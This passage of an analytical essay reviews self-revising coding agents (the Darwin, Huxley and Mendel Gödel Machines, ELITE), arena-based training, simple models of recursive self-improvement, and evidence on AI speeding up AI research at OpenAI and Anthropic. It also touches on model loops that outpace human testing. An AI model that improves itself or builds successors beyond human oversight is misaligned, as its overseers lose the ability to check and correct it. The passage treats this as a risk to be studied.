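| AgentEvolver, in the main results | 2.73 | 2.80 | 2.67 |
| AgentEvolver, in the appendix | 4.50 | 6.10 | 4.00 |
| Random moves | 2.34 | 2.34 | 2.34 |

PromptEvolver scored almost twice as many points as BaseAgent with Claude 3.7, though it still won only one game in ten. With Mistral Large, it scored a tenth of a point more than BaseAgent, a difference too small to be meaningful over ten games.

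The two sets of AgentEvolver scores conflict, and neither matches the gains of 34% to 40% over random play that the paper reports. A rise from 2.34 to 2.80 is 20%, and a rise to 6.10 is 161%. AgentEvolver's score also comes from the best of ten versions, apparently in the same games used to pick that version, so luck will have raised it.

AgentEvolver is bot revision, since only the game-playing program changed. PromptEvolver is harder to classify because its player is a language model that chooses its own moves, which makes the player's prompt part of a scaffold, but a different agent, the Evolver, edits that prompt. The Evolver's own instructions and tools did not change. AgentEvolver's helpers kept memories of earlier rounds, but Belle and colleagues did not test whether those memories would help with another game.

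### The Darwin Gödel Machine

The idea behind scaffold revision goes back to Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, a theoretical program that rewrites its own code once it has proved the change is beneficial. Such proofs are infeasible for real software. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) replaced the proof with a test on coding tasks.

The system keeps an archive of agents, which at first contains a single simple one. It then repeats four steps:

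1. The outer algorithm picks a parent from the archive. It favours agents with high scores and few children, but every agent has some chance.
2. The parent reads the logs of its own coding attempts, proposes a new feature and writes it into a copy of its own code.
3. The new agent attempts ten coding tasks, which show whether it can still edit code at all. If it can, it goes on to a larger set.
4. The new agent joins the archive if it still works, even if it scored lower than its parent.

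With Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the best agent after 80 rounds solved 50.0% of tasks from SWE-bench Verified, up from 20.0%. On Polyglot, a set of programming exercises in several languages, the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%, with Claude making the edits and o3-mini solving the exercises. Newer models have long surpassed these scores, but later systems still use the same basic loop.

The edits were ordinary engineering. The first agent could only view or replace whole files, while its descendants could view selected lines and replace short passages. They also made several attempts at each task and used another model call to choose the best one.

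During the search, the system scored its Polyglot agents on only 50 exercises, and the best agent solved 38.0% of them. It solved 30.7% of the full set of 225. If it did equally well on the original 50 both times, it solved about 29% of the other 175. Some of the apparent gain therefore came from choosing an agent that suited the 50 exercises, but the success rate on the other 175 still doubled.

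Zhang and colleagues compared the system with two reduced versions. In one, the original agent made every edit, so improved agents never edited their successors. This version improved early and then levelled off, which supports the claim that the revised agents were also better at revising. The other version had no archive and always edited the latest agent, so one bad edit held back every later agent.

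They also froze the best agents and tested each on the other benchmark. The agent developed on SWE-bench scored 28.9% on Polyglot, about twice the starting agent's score, but the one developed on Polyglot reached only 24.5% on SWE-bench, against 20.0% for the starting agent. The improvements did not depend on one model. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet in place of the older model, the SWE-bench scaffold scored 59.5% and the original scaffold 19.0%.

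The loop is based on the assumption that an agent that is better at coding tasks is also better at improving itself, which may often be wrong. Zhou and colleagues point out that a successor, the Huxley-Gödel Machine, builds on the observation that a high-scoring agent can have poor descendants, so it chooses parents by how well their descendants have done.

### Learning from several failures at once

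In both of these systems, an agent usually bases an edit on one failed task. *Mendel Gödel Machine* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, August 2026) added two other kinds of edit. In one, the agent compares its attempts at two tasks and looks for a shared weakness. In the other, it compares its failed attempt at a task with another lineage's attempt at the same task and adapts whatever worked there. Both use records already in the archive, so they need no extra test runs.

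Liu and colleagues give a simple model of why comparison should help. Suppose a task succeeds only if every part of the scaffold that it relies on works. After a failure, the agent has a set $C$ of parts that might be to blame. If it picks one at random and can repair a faulty part with probability $s$, its chance of a successful repair is

$$p = s \times \frac{\text{number of faulty parts in } C}{\text{number of parts in } C}.$$

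Suppose a failed task relies on five parts, one of them faulty, and $s = 0.6$. The chance of a repair is 12%. If a second task failed because of the same part, and the two tasks share only two parts, the chance rises to 30%. But if the failures had different causes, the shared parts may all be sound, in which case the comparison will mislead the agent. The proof assumes that this does not happen.

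The experiments compared the system with the Huxley-Gödel Machine. Both used the open model Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, started from the same scaffold and had the same budget of 200 task evaluations and 24 edits. The last two rows show results for scaffolds evolved on Polyglot and tested on benchmarks not used in the search.

| Test | Starting scaffold | Huxley-Gödel Machine | Mendel Gödel Machine |
|---|---|---|---|
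| SWE-bench Verified, 60 tasks | 68.3% | 73.3% | 78.3% |
| Polyglot subset | 50.8% | 77.9% | 93.2% |
| From Polyglot to SWE-bench Pro | 16.7% | 13.3% | 26.7% |
| From Polyglot to SWE-bench Multilingual | 41.7% | 43.3% | 55.0% |

The two systems differ by three tasks out of 60 on SWE-bench Verified, which could easily be chance, but the Polyglot difference is much larger. The last two rows are the most informative because the Huxley-Gödel Machine's 27-point gain on Polyglot disappeared almost entirely on new benchmarks. A large gain on the tasks that guide a search can predict gains on other tasks poorly.

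Removing either kind of comparison lowered the Polyglot score. Without comparisons between lineages, the score fell to 74.6%, slightly below that of the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which makes no comparisons. Either comparing only its own failures lowers an agent's score, or the results vary by several points from run to run. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that cost limited the number of independent runs.

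### Revising a scaffold without test scores

In *Evaluation-Free Recursive Self-Improvement for Coding Agents*, Ren, Rong and colleagues (November 2026) asked whether a system needs any task scores to choose its edits. In their system, ELITE, the model reads the agent's source code and proposes seven improvements, each aimed at a specific limitation. It implements each improvement in a separate copy of the agent. Scripts then check that each copy compiles, loads and has the required interfaces.

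The model next reads the surviving copies to find changes that work well together, overlap or conflict. It then combines a compatible selection into one new agent. If that agent passes stricter checks, including a short trial of its main functions, it becomes the next parent. Otherwise the old parent stays. The process runs for ten generations, and a new agent's success on coding tasks never influences selection.

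Ren and colleagues compared ELITE with the Darwin and Huxley-Gödel Machines, using DeepSeek-V4-Flash. The scores are averages of three complete runs of each system.

| | SWE-bench Pro, 60 tasks | SWE-bench Verified | Polyglot | Hours per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 60.0% | 64.0% | 64.0% | – |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | 86.7% | 63.3% | 62.7% | 43.2 |
| Huxley-Gödel Machine | 88.3% | 65.3% | 64.7% | 15.7 |
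| ELITE | 85.6% | 73.3% | 69.3% | 4.9 |

The scores in the first column favor the two older systems, because those systems chose their agents by results on the same 60 tasks, and ELITE did not use those results. On the other two benchmarks, the older systems' gains disappeared, while ELITE kept part of its gain. A variant that tested all seven copies on 30 of the SWE-bench Pro tasks and kept the best one similarly scored 91.7% on SWE-bench Pro but less than ELITE on both of the other benchmarks, though this was a single run.

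Without the checks, the final agents averaged 59.4%, 51.3% and 45.3%, worse than the starting agent on all three benchmarks.

In one run that Ren and colleagues examined closely, most of the improvement came from the first accepted revision, which raised the SWE-bench Pro score from 60.0% to 81.7%. The four later revisions added only five points. Six of the first seven edits, each applied alone, raised the score to between 76.7% and 83.3%. The starting scaffold evidently had flaws that a capable model could find by reading the code. Fixing them is useful, but doing so once doesn't show that a system can keep improving.

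A better scaffold has fewer such flaws, but even an established one with a current model had room to improve. Ren and colleagues also started from mini-swe-agent, the scaffold that CodeClash uses, with the much stronger model Claude Opus 5.5. After six accepted revisions, the score on SWE-bench Pro rose from 71.7% to 83.3%, a net gain of seven tasks out of 60. Scores on SWE-bench Verified and Polyglot rose by eight and six points.

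These comparisons don't include an unrevised agent that uses the same computing budget to try each task more often. *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, July 2026) tested this alternative. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, scaffold revision did no better than simple methods that spend the budget on the task itself, and the revised scaffolds generalised poorly. But on ARC-AGI-3, a set of interactive games whose rules the agent must discover, scaffolds revised for a specific task did 80% better than a search baseline with the same budget. On the games in EdgeBench, they did 11% better.

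### Training a model on arena play

Scaffold revision and weight training can also alternate. *Self-Evolving Coding Agents via Harness-Policy Optimization* (2026) describes a system in which the model proposes changes to its scaffold and trains with the best one. The next scaffold search then uses the tasks the model still fails. The system's average score on three coding benchmarks rose from 57.8% to 64.8%, more than with either method alone.

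The main evidence on training a model's weights for programming games is a BattleSnake study by Zhang, who is not part of the Darwin Gödel Machine group. One version of Qwen3-Coder-30B, trained on up to 430 rewritten trajectories from Claude Sonnet 4.5, beat the original model but lost every round to Claude. The table also includes Zhang's other versions. The scores exclude rounds in which a bot failed outright, and the count of excluded rounds is an estimate based on the usual 15 rounds per tournament.

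| Training data | Opponent | Won–lost–tied | Excluded rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude's trajectories, 6 turns at a time | Original model | 9–3–1 | 2 |
| The same | Qwen3 Coder Plus | 12–0–0 | 3 |
| The same | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0–15–0 | 0 |
| Claude's trajectories, 4 turns at a time | Original model | 6–2–1 | 6 |
| Claude's trajectories, 2 turns at a time | Original model | 1–12–0 | 2 |
| Claude's trajectories, 8 turns at a time | Original model | 1–12–1 | 1 |
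| The model's own games against itself | Original model | 8–2–0 | 5 |

Both models caused such failures in the 9–3 result, so the score compares only their working snakes. Twelve decisive rounds is also a small sample. If the two models were equally good and the rounds independent, one of them would still win at least nine about 15% of the time. Rounds in a tournament are not independent, so the evidence is weaker than this figure suggests.

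The outcome also depended heavily on how many turns of a trajectory the model saw at once. The version that saw four turns won, while the versions that saw two and eight lost badly, although all three learned from the same teacher and each used only about 150 trajectories.

Learning from Claude's trajectories is distillation, in which a weaker model imitates a stronger one, so it isn't evidence that a model can improve through its own play. The result in the last row is closer to such evidence, because the model learned from games against itself and won eight rounds to two.

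Even that result may not mean overall progress. The version Zhang trained to favour edits followed by checks beat the self-play version three rounds to one, but lost to the original model. The self-play version beat the original, so the three models form a cycle. With so few rounds this could be chance, but it shows why a model's win over its earlier version is weak evidence of overall progress, as it is for bots.

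### Weights and code in real-time games

Qiu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Think Offline, Act in Real Time*, studied both weight training and code revision in November. Their agents play browser games, seeing only the screen, and the games keep running while the agents think. In one approach, a small model, RTC-2B, chooses the actions and improves through training. In the other, a larger model, Qwen3.8-27B, writes a program, watches it play for up to a minute, and revises it, with at most eight such trials.

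The researchers tried to improve RTC-2B's weights on a single game, Stack, in which the player drops moving blocks to build a tower of 30 layers. GPT-6 Astra directed most of the work. It built a simulator of the game, prepared training examples and revised the procedure based on the results, while people made adjustments only between stages. The average tower rose from 1.75 layers to 2.25 after training on examples, and to 3.25 after reinforcement learning. Each average covers four games. A hand-written program for the simulator completed the tower in 14 of 16 games, so the task was possible with the same images and a three-second delay.

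Across the benchmark's 170 tasks in 34 games, code revision achieved 47.80% of the possible progress on average, compared with 30.90% for RTC-2B. In Edge Surf, where the target was 800 points, RTC-2B scored 485, the first program scored 751, and its revision scored 893.

Qiu and colleagues conclude that storing what a model learns in a program works better than retraining the model on one game. They may be right, but their two main results come from different tests. They measured the gain from weight training on Stack, while the code result is an average over all the tasks and uses a much larger model. Each code run is also scored by the best of up to eight programs, whereas RTC-2B is scored on one three-minute game.

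A fairer comparison used Qwen3.8-27B for both, on 31 tasks. Its programs made 32.30% progress, and the model made 26.46% when it played directly. The difference of 5.84 points has a 95% interval from −1.60 to 13.15, so it could be zero. This comparison also tests code against direct play without training, and doesn't show what further training of the larger model would have achieved.

An advantage of changing weights is that training can improve a model's play in games it was not trained on, whereas the Edge Surf program would be no help in Stack. Before the Stack experiment, the researchers trained RTC-2B on 395 other browser games, none of which were used in the 31 tasks. Its progress on those tasks rose from 5.08% to 17.68% when it imitated Qwen3.8-27B, and then to 21.82% with reinforcement learning on its own play.

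### Arenas as a source of training signal

Yang and colleagues propose arenas such as CodeClash as training grounds, because opponents can keep improving and the signal need not run out. A common form of reinforcement learning shows what this means. The model makes several attempts at the same task, and training strengthens the choices in attempts that did better than average. If attempt $i$ earns reward $R_i$, its weight in training is

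$$A_i = \frac{R_i-\bar R}{s_R},$$

where $\bar R$ is the average reward of the group and $s_R$ its standard deviation. If the model wins every time, every $R_i-\bar R$ is zero and it learns nothing. The same happens if it always loses, as Claude Sonnet 4.5 did against the human-written bot gigachad. For a simple win or loss, the rewards vary most when the model wins half the time, so an opponent of similar strength is the most useful.

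A tournament result is nevertheless a crude reward. An agent can take up to 450 turns over 15 rounds, and a single result doesn't show which of them mattered. Qiu and colleagues had this problem in much shorter games. They saw no clear improvement when every reply in a game shared one reward, so they rewarded each reply according to how the score changed afterwards. An arena could similarly use the margin in each round as a reward. Training would still be slow, because eight CodeClash tournaments at 75 minutes each take ten hours to run and would supply just one group of attempts. Opponents that keep changing can also make the model cycle back to earlier strategies, unless training includes older opponents.

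### Choosing scaffolds by head-to-head games

Arena results could be used to select scaffolds as well as to train models. Two versions of an agent would each write a bot, the bots would play each other, and the version whose bot did better would be kept. No published system appears to do this.

*DemoEvolve* (Che, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes the closest example. One of its experiments uses Liar's Dice, a two-player bluffing game in which a language model makes the moves. A separate coding agent revises the scaffold around that model, and the version that does best in a handful of games is selected. In all six comparisons, with GPT-5.4 and the small Qwen-3.5-4B in various pairings, the selected scaffold did better than the original in new games. The average reward rose from 0.392 to 0.800.

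However, the coding agent never revised its own scaffold, and the new games were more rounds of Liar's Dice. Many of the changes were specific to that game, such as estimates of how likely a bid was to be true. For the weaker model, fixed thresholds in the scaffold sometimes determined nearly all the decisions, which made the scaffold more or less a bot.

The same study shows how easily selection by game results can go wrong. In the card game Balatro, a scaffold revised without human demonstrations raised the average from 17.00 to 19.33 on the games used for selection. Che and colleagues then found that a programming error had kept the scaffold's new component from ever running. In unseen games, the revised scaffold scored 16.33, slightly below the original's 16.83.

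### An experiment on transfer

A fairly small experiment could show whether arenas can produce better agents. An agent with one model and a starting scaffold $S_0$, for example mini-swe-agent, would play tournaments in three practice games, perhaps BattleSnake, Halite and RoboCode, and revise its scaffold after each tournament. A revision would be kept only if agents using it beat agents using the current scaffold and some older ones. After a set number of revisions, the researchers would freeze the final scaffold, $S^*$.

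They would then give $S^*$ and an untouched copy of $S_0$ the same model and have them compete in unseen games, such as Core War, RobotRumble and poker. Both would start with identical files and no notes from the practice games. If $w_g$ is the share of tournaments that $S^*$ wins in game $g$, the average gain over $G$ unseen games is

$$\Delta = \frac{1}{G}\sum_{g=1}^{G} w_g - 0.5.$$

Both versions would also attempt ordinary coding tasks that were not used in the revision phase. *Can LLMs Improve Their Own Harness?* (2026) describes a similar design for ARC-AGI-3, in which models build and revise a game-playing scaffold and are then tested on held-out games that gave them no feedback. In that design, however, the scaffold the model works in while editing stays fixed.

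The two versions need equal budgets for model calls, tokens and running time in the test. Otherwise, $S^*$ could win just by making five attempts where $S_0$ makes one, as some of the Darwin Gödel Machine's revisions did. The revision phase also uses many resources, so a second comparison should give $S_0$ the same amount for extra attempts and practice games. Wang and colleagues' results suggest that $S_0$ with this larger budget would be a strong baseline.

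ELITE's agents improved substantially without any task results, so a better $S^*$ would not prove that the agent had learned anything from the tournaments. As a further control, a third copy should make the same number of revisions with the same budget but without seeing match results. Only the difference between it and $S^*$ would measure what the tournaments contributed.

If the true win rate of $S^*$ were 60%, researchers would need about 200 tournaments to have an 80% chance of detecting the advantage. At 75 minutes each, these would take 250 hours of running time, which could be spread over many machines. Researchers would also have to repeat the revision phase several times, because they can't tell from 200 tournaments with one scaffold whether the method usually works or produced one lucky result.

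If $S^*$ won only in the practice games, its revisions would be little more than game-specific code in a different place. If it improved in unseen games but not in ordinary coding, that would suggest the agent had built better tools for competition, such as a general program for finding the decisive moment in a match log. If it improved in both, that would mean playing games had made it a better programmer, but its skill at making the next revision would need a separate test.

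## What these loops show about recursive self-improvement

In recursive self-improvement, each improvement makes the system better at producing the next one. Evidence for it has to show that whatever makes the improvements is getting better at making them. A stronger bot, or even a better scaffold, does not show this on its own.

### From Good's machine to AI companies

The British statistician I. J. Good gave the best-known description of recursive self-improvement in the mid-1960s. *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* describes a hypothetical machine that surpasses people at every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is one of those activities, it could design a better machine, which could then design an even better one. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion". He thought such a machine would be the last invention people needed to make, provided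 it was docile enough to tell them how to control it.

Good's essay contained no algorithm. Ren and colleagues recount that Schmidhuber described concrete algorithms from 1987, including an evolutionary search that also acts on its own improvement procedure. The Gödel machine followed in 2003.

"Recursive self-improvement" now has two common uses. In research on coding agents, it usually means revising the scaffold while the model's weights stay fixed, as in the ELITE system. In debates about AI companies, it means a loop across a whole organisation, in which models help researchers write code, run experiments and design training methods, and the better models that result help more. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, uses the second sense in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He writes that uncertainty about alignment, meaning whether models reliably do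 what their developers intend, makes it necessary to avoid recursive self-improvement without human oversight.

The main concern is speed. Evaluators need time to design tests, run them and understand the failures, and developers need time to fix what the tests reveal. Suppose a company takes a year to build each new model and three months to test it. If AI cuts development time to three months and testing still takes three months, each model may have finished helping to build its successor by the time its own tests are complete. A fault that the tests would have caught could then affect the next model too. AI may also speed up testing, but people would then depend on models they have not finished checking.

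### A small model of compounding

Let $s_t$ be a system's skill at improving itself after $t$ rounds. Suppose it starts at 1, and each round adds 0.1 times the current skill raised to a power $b$:

$$s_{t+1} = s_t + 0.1\,s_t^{\,b}.$$

| Value of $b$ | After 3 rounds | After 5 rounds | After 10 rounds | After 12 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.30 | 1.50 | 2.0 | 2.2 |
| 1 | 1.33 | 1.61 | 2.6 | 3.1 |
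| 2 | 1.37 | 1.80 | 6.1 | 19.7 |

If $b=0$, a more skilled system improves no faster than a less skilled one, and skill grows by the same amount every round. If $b=1$, skill grows by 10% every round. If $b$ is above 1, the percentage rises each round, which resembles Good's explosion. Any $b$ above 0 counts as recursive self-improvement, but percentage growth can still slow if $b$ is below 1.

The three curves are hard to tell apart at first. After three rounds, the skill levels differ by about 5%, much less than the uncertainty in most experiments on self-revising agents. By the time the difference is obvious, the $b=2$ system is already improving very quickly.

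Revising the bot doesn't change the agent, so $s$ is constant, apart from whatever help the agent's notes provide. Even if the bot became six times stronger by any measure, that would be no evidence about $b$. Faster and faster improvement wouldn't be evidence either, since an agent may find the most important bug late in the tournament.

Even when the editor does change, $b$ depends on the unit of skill. Elo is a logarithmic scale, so a gain of 50 points per round multiplies the odds of winning by about 1.33 per round. This is steady growth in points ($b=0$) but exponential growth in odds ($b=1$). A more useful unit for this question would be the amount of research a system can complete in a fixed time.

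Scaffold revision can provide some evidence about $b$, because the editor changes. Researchers would measure the editor's skill before two successive revisions, $s_1$ and $s_2$, and the gains that those revisions produce, $\Delta_1$ and $\Delta_2$. Then

$$b = \frac{\ln(\Delta_2/\Delta_1)}{\ln(s_2/s_1)}.$$

If skill rises from 1 to 1.1 and the gain rises from 0.1 to 0.121, $b$ is 2. If the gain rises only to 0.11, $b$ is 1. To tell these cases apart, the experiment would have to detect a 10% difference between two small gains, and no published study of self-revising agents is nearly that precise. The Darwin Gödel Machine's comparison with a fixed editor suggests only that $b$ was above zero for a time. ELITE's gains shrank sharply after its first accepted revision, but gains on a score capped at 100% must eventually shrink anyway.

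### Whether arenas resemble AI research

The case for arenas starts with the similarity between the work they require and AI research. Yang and colleagues designed CodeClash around the view that software development is a continuous loop in which developers propose a change, deploy it, analyse the results and decide what to do next. AI researchers follow a similar loop when they see that a training run has gone wrong, form a hypothesis about the cause, change the code and try again.

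Most coding benchmarks leave out much of this loop because they tell the model what to fix. An arena agent has to decide for itself, over many rounds, what to measure, which experiment to run and whether the result justifies the change. The faults that Yang and colleagues found, such as unsupported explanations and untested edits, would be serious problems in a laboratory. An agent that blames a lost game on a collision it never saw might also blame a failed training run on the wrong part of the code.

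The main objection is that games make this loop unusually easy, because feedback comes much faster than in AI research. *gw's Shortform* (2026), by the pseudonymous writer gw, reports outside estimates that the largest training runs take three to four months. In three months, one pair of agents could finish about 1,700 CodeClash tournaments one after another. An agent that improves by trying many ideas could do well in a game and still be of little use when it gets only one attempt.

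Games also have an exact result, a win or a loss, while AI researchers often disagree about what to measure. A change to a training method may improve one benchmark, harm another and make the model harder to control. Even exact tests can miss qualities that matter to people. METR's *Notes* include a March 2026 finding that project maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the recent AI-written patches that passed SWE-bench Verified's tests.

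Codebases are also much smaller in games. A BattleSnake bot can fit in one file, whereas a change to a company's training software may affect thousands of machines and the work of many teams. Finally, a gain in one setting may not transfer to another. For example, most of the Huxley-Gödel Machine's gain on Polyglot did not transfer.

Like games, some AI research has tests that are fast, exact and cheap to run. Researchers can time a training script, or train a small model to see whether a new method lowers its error. If AI takes over this kind of work first, games may be a reasonable model of the early stages of automation, even if they are a poor model of choosing a research direction.

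The sceptic can answer that evaluators should then test agents on those research tasks. The NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible, is closer to AI research than BattleSnake and has a similarly clear score. METR has classified the human and AI contributions to it. But the speedrun has serious limits as evidence. A summary by 4o4-ai lists several of METR's cautions: the models may have seen the winning ideas in training, the public record omits failed attempts, and methods that work on a model with 124 million parameters may not work on a much larger one. Models may also have seen winning ideas for a programming game in training, and such a game is further from AI research.

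A poor result in an arena is also weak evidence that a model cannot contribute to research. In October 2026, GPT-6 Astra's StarCraft bots rarely beat the best human-written ones, although OpenAI's models were already producing major results in mathematics. A model may be weak at writing a StarCraft bot in an hour but strong at tasks where it has more time, better training or help from experts.

Arenas allow controlled experiments, which company data do not. Researchers can freeze an opponent, remove the logs, swap one scaffold for another and repeat the experiment as often as their budget allows. Nobody can rerun a year of work at an AI company with an older model. Arenas are therefore useful for testing methods of measuring self-improvement, including the transfer experiment with frozen scaffolds, though they are poorly suited to estimating how quickly AI research itself is accelerating.

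### OpenAI's pretraining-loss record

A more direct measure is how well successive models predict text. During pretraining, a model learns to predict the next token from the ones before it. If it gives probability $p_i$ to the token that actually comes next, its loss over $N$ tokens is

$$L = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ln p_i.$$

Researchers also call this log-perplexity. A lower loss means better predictions, and $e^{-L}$ is the typical probability the model gave the correct token.

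*Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), published in November, gives OpenAI's record of this measure. Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wanted developers to adopt it as a shared basis for safety standards. According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), GPT-3.5's loss was about 0.99, GPT-4's was about 0.91, and a model with a loss of about 0.76 began producing groundbreaking mathematics. If these losses use natural logarithms, the typical probability assigned to the correct token rose from 37% to 40% and then to 47%.

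*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), an analysis for METR, covers 13 models measured on the same held-out text from OpenAI's codebase. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, roughly seven times as fast. Other ways of fitting the trend put the speed-up at between four and ten times, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026).

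OpenAI expects further transformative capabilities at a loss of about 0.68 to 0.70. Moving from 0.76 to 0.69 would take about five months at the newer rate, compared with more than three years at the older rate.

This record can show whether the models themselves improved, which a tournament cannot, because the test stayed the same while the models changed. The test involves no opponents, so a model cannot look good just because its rival is weak. The record also covers about four years of models, whereas a CodeClash tournament follows one agent for little more than an hour.

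The loss record does not show what caused the acceleration. Pachocki sees AI as a possible source of future advances and wrote that an "avalanche" of fundamental improvements in pretraining could conceivably come as soon as 2027. But gw argues that ordinary human research may explain the fall so far. OpenAI had reportedly struggled to scale up pretraining for two years, and its president, Greg Brockman, described a model finished around March 2026 as the result of two years of research. Applying a backlog of ideas with more computing power could produce a sharp drop without any help from AI. If so, the pace should slow once OpenAI has used up the backlog, and another year of data could show whether it does.

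The measurement may also exaggerate the break. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that OpenAI changed how it splits text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, which might affect comparisons between older and newer models. But that change came well before 2026, so it cannot easily explain a break that year. The held-out dataset is also small, and the philosopher Toby Ord has suggested that the curve's shape could be an artefact.

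Loss also omits what a model learns after pretraining. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) gives the example of GPT-4o and o3, which had about the same loss but scored 127 and 149 on a capability index, largely because of reinforcement learning. Conversely, Techkoll reports that the break in OpenAI's loss does not appear in two indices that combine results from many benchmarks. METR researchers suggest that models differ in how well they use a long answer to work through a problem, a skill that raises benchmark scores but has little effect on loss.

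Anthropic published its own loss curve in December. Its loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, but the change is less clear than OpenAI's. The two companies used different text, so their loss levels are not comparable.

### Measurements of AI doing AI research

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) looked more directly at the loop inside a company. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarises it. Over eleven weeks, METR interviewed about 15 Anthropic employees and studied internal data on benchmarks, computing power, staff numbers and AI use.

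METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not have been surprised if the true figure were near 1.3 or 3 times as fast. The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark scores. The index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. This estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analysed the data, and it fell to 1.4 when METR included models from all developers.

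METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration. No arena could support this claim, because it concerns the rate at which a company produces new models. It is also the least certain part of METR's assessment. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot check how METR reached the figure.

The public data fit at least one other explanation. *nostalgebraist's Shortform* points out that OpenAI's progress on the index roughly doubled in speed in 2024, when the company introduced models trained by reinforcement learning to reason before answering. Anthropic's progress doubled in speed only in late 2025. If each company had one such jump, Anthropic's may be the same effect occurring later. METR thinks that factors other than AI probably influenced the acceleration in late 2025, but it also saw evidence that nostalgebraist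 had not seen.

Computing power may account for another part. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a model in which software progress depends on research labour $L$, whether human or AI, and on the computing power $C$ available for experiments:

$$\text{progress} \propto L^{0.55}\,C^{0.45}.$$

If AI doubles the effective amount of labour and $C$ stays the same, progress is about 1.46 times as fast. Doubling the pace through labour alone would take about 3.5 times as much labour. Tadepalli argues that a company whose researchers become more productive has a strong incentive to give them more compute too, and that accounting for this reduces AI's share of the acceleration to less than half. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration, but Tadepalli's argument is about compute for experiments.

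*Updates from METR report* (Davidson, 2026) separates the loop into stages. Better models supply more research labour, which increases total research effort, which in turn produces better models. This helps explain why a doubling in speed does not by itself imply an explosion. For example, suppose AI labour grows as the square of skill, computing power is fixed and Tadepalli's formula holds. If improvements never become harder to find, $b$ is $0.55 \times 2 = 1.1$, just enough for growth to accelerate. If the difficulty rises with the square root of skill, $b$ falls to 0.6.

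Davidson takes METR's assessment as strong evidence that AI will automate its own research sooner than he had expected, but only moderate evidence that progress will then keep accelerating. The assessment weakens the view that a shortage of computing power would immediately stop any gain from extra labour. A shortage could still matter later, and Tadepalli's objection suggests it may have mattered less so far because the company kept adding compute. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

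A controlled experiment avoids many of these attribution problems. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot in which participants spent eight hours speeding up a script for fine-tuning a model. METR randomly assigned each participant either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5. People with Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to reach the result that people with Opus 4.6 reached in eight, which means they worked 1.8 times as fast.

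Random assignment makes it much more likely that the newer model caused the difference. The task is real AI engineering, so the result bears more directly on recursive self-improvement than a win in Halite would. But the pilot covers only one task, which has a fast, exact score, and it compares two models with each other, not with people working unaided. It also does not show how much faster a company would produce its next model.

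Measures based on the amount of code are harder to interpret. Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as they had before AI. Kwa, a METR researcher, argued in July that this implies coding agents had more than doubled individual researchers' productivity, though others at METR disagree. More code does not necessarily mean proportionally more progress, just as larger edits were not associated with more wins in CodeClash.

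There is also evidence that benchmarks exaggerate what models can do in ordinary research. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares estimates extrapolated from benchmark scores with OpenAI's and Google's internal data on how long a task, in human working time, their models can complete with 80% reliability. The estimates were 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's. If clean benchmarks can differ that much from practice inside AI companies, forecasts of AI research based on games call for at least as much caution. However, the data do not contradict METR's main estimate, because models that do many short tasks well can speed up research even if people still direct the longer projects.

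### Safety thresholds

AI companies have written safety frameworks that call for stronger precautions when models reach certain capabilities. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework set two thresholds for AI self-improvement. A model reached "High" if its effect, compared with 2024, was like giving every OpenAI researcher a very capable mid-career research engineer as an assistant. It reached "Critical" if it could fully automate AI research. Signs of this would be an agent better than human research scientists, or several months in which OpenAI produced each new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024.

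As of May 2025, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy had a threshold for a "dramatic acceleration" of AI progress, meaning roughly two years of progress, at the average pace of 2018 to early 2024, in a single year. Anthropic was still using a threshold with that name in November 2026. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Ajeya Cotra of METR, after reading METR's assessment, thought models had already crossed it.

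Neither company appears to use competitive coding games as evidence for these thresholds. For its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic relied on internal tests of AI research, monitoring for signs of acceleration, and a staff survey, according to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*. These sources bear more directly on the thresholds than a game does, but they were not necessarily reliable. In its original review, METR (2026) found that the survey was too small and that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a negative one. It also objected that Anthropic's argument overlooked the possibility that research could accelerate greatly before it is fully automated. METR still agreed, based on other evidence, that the risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 automating research was very low.

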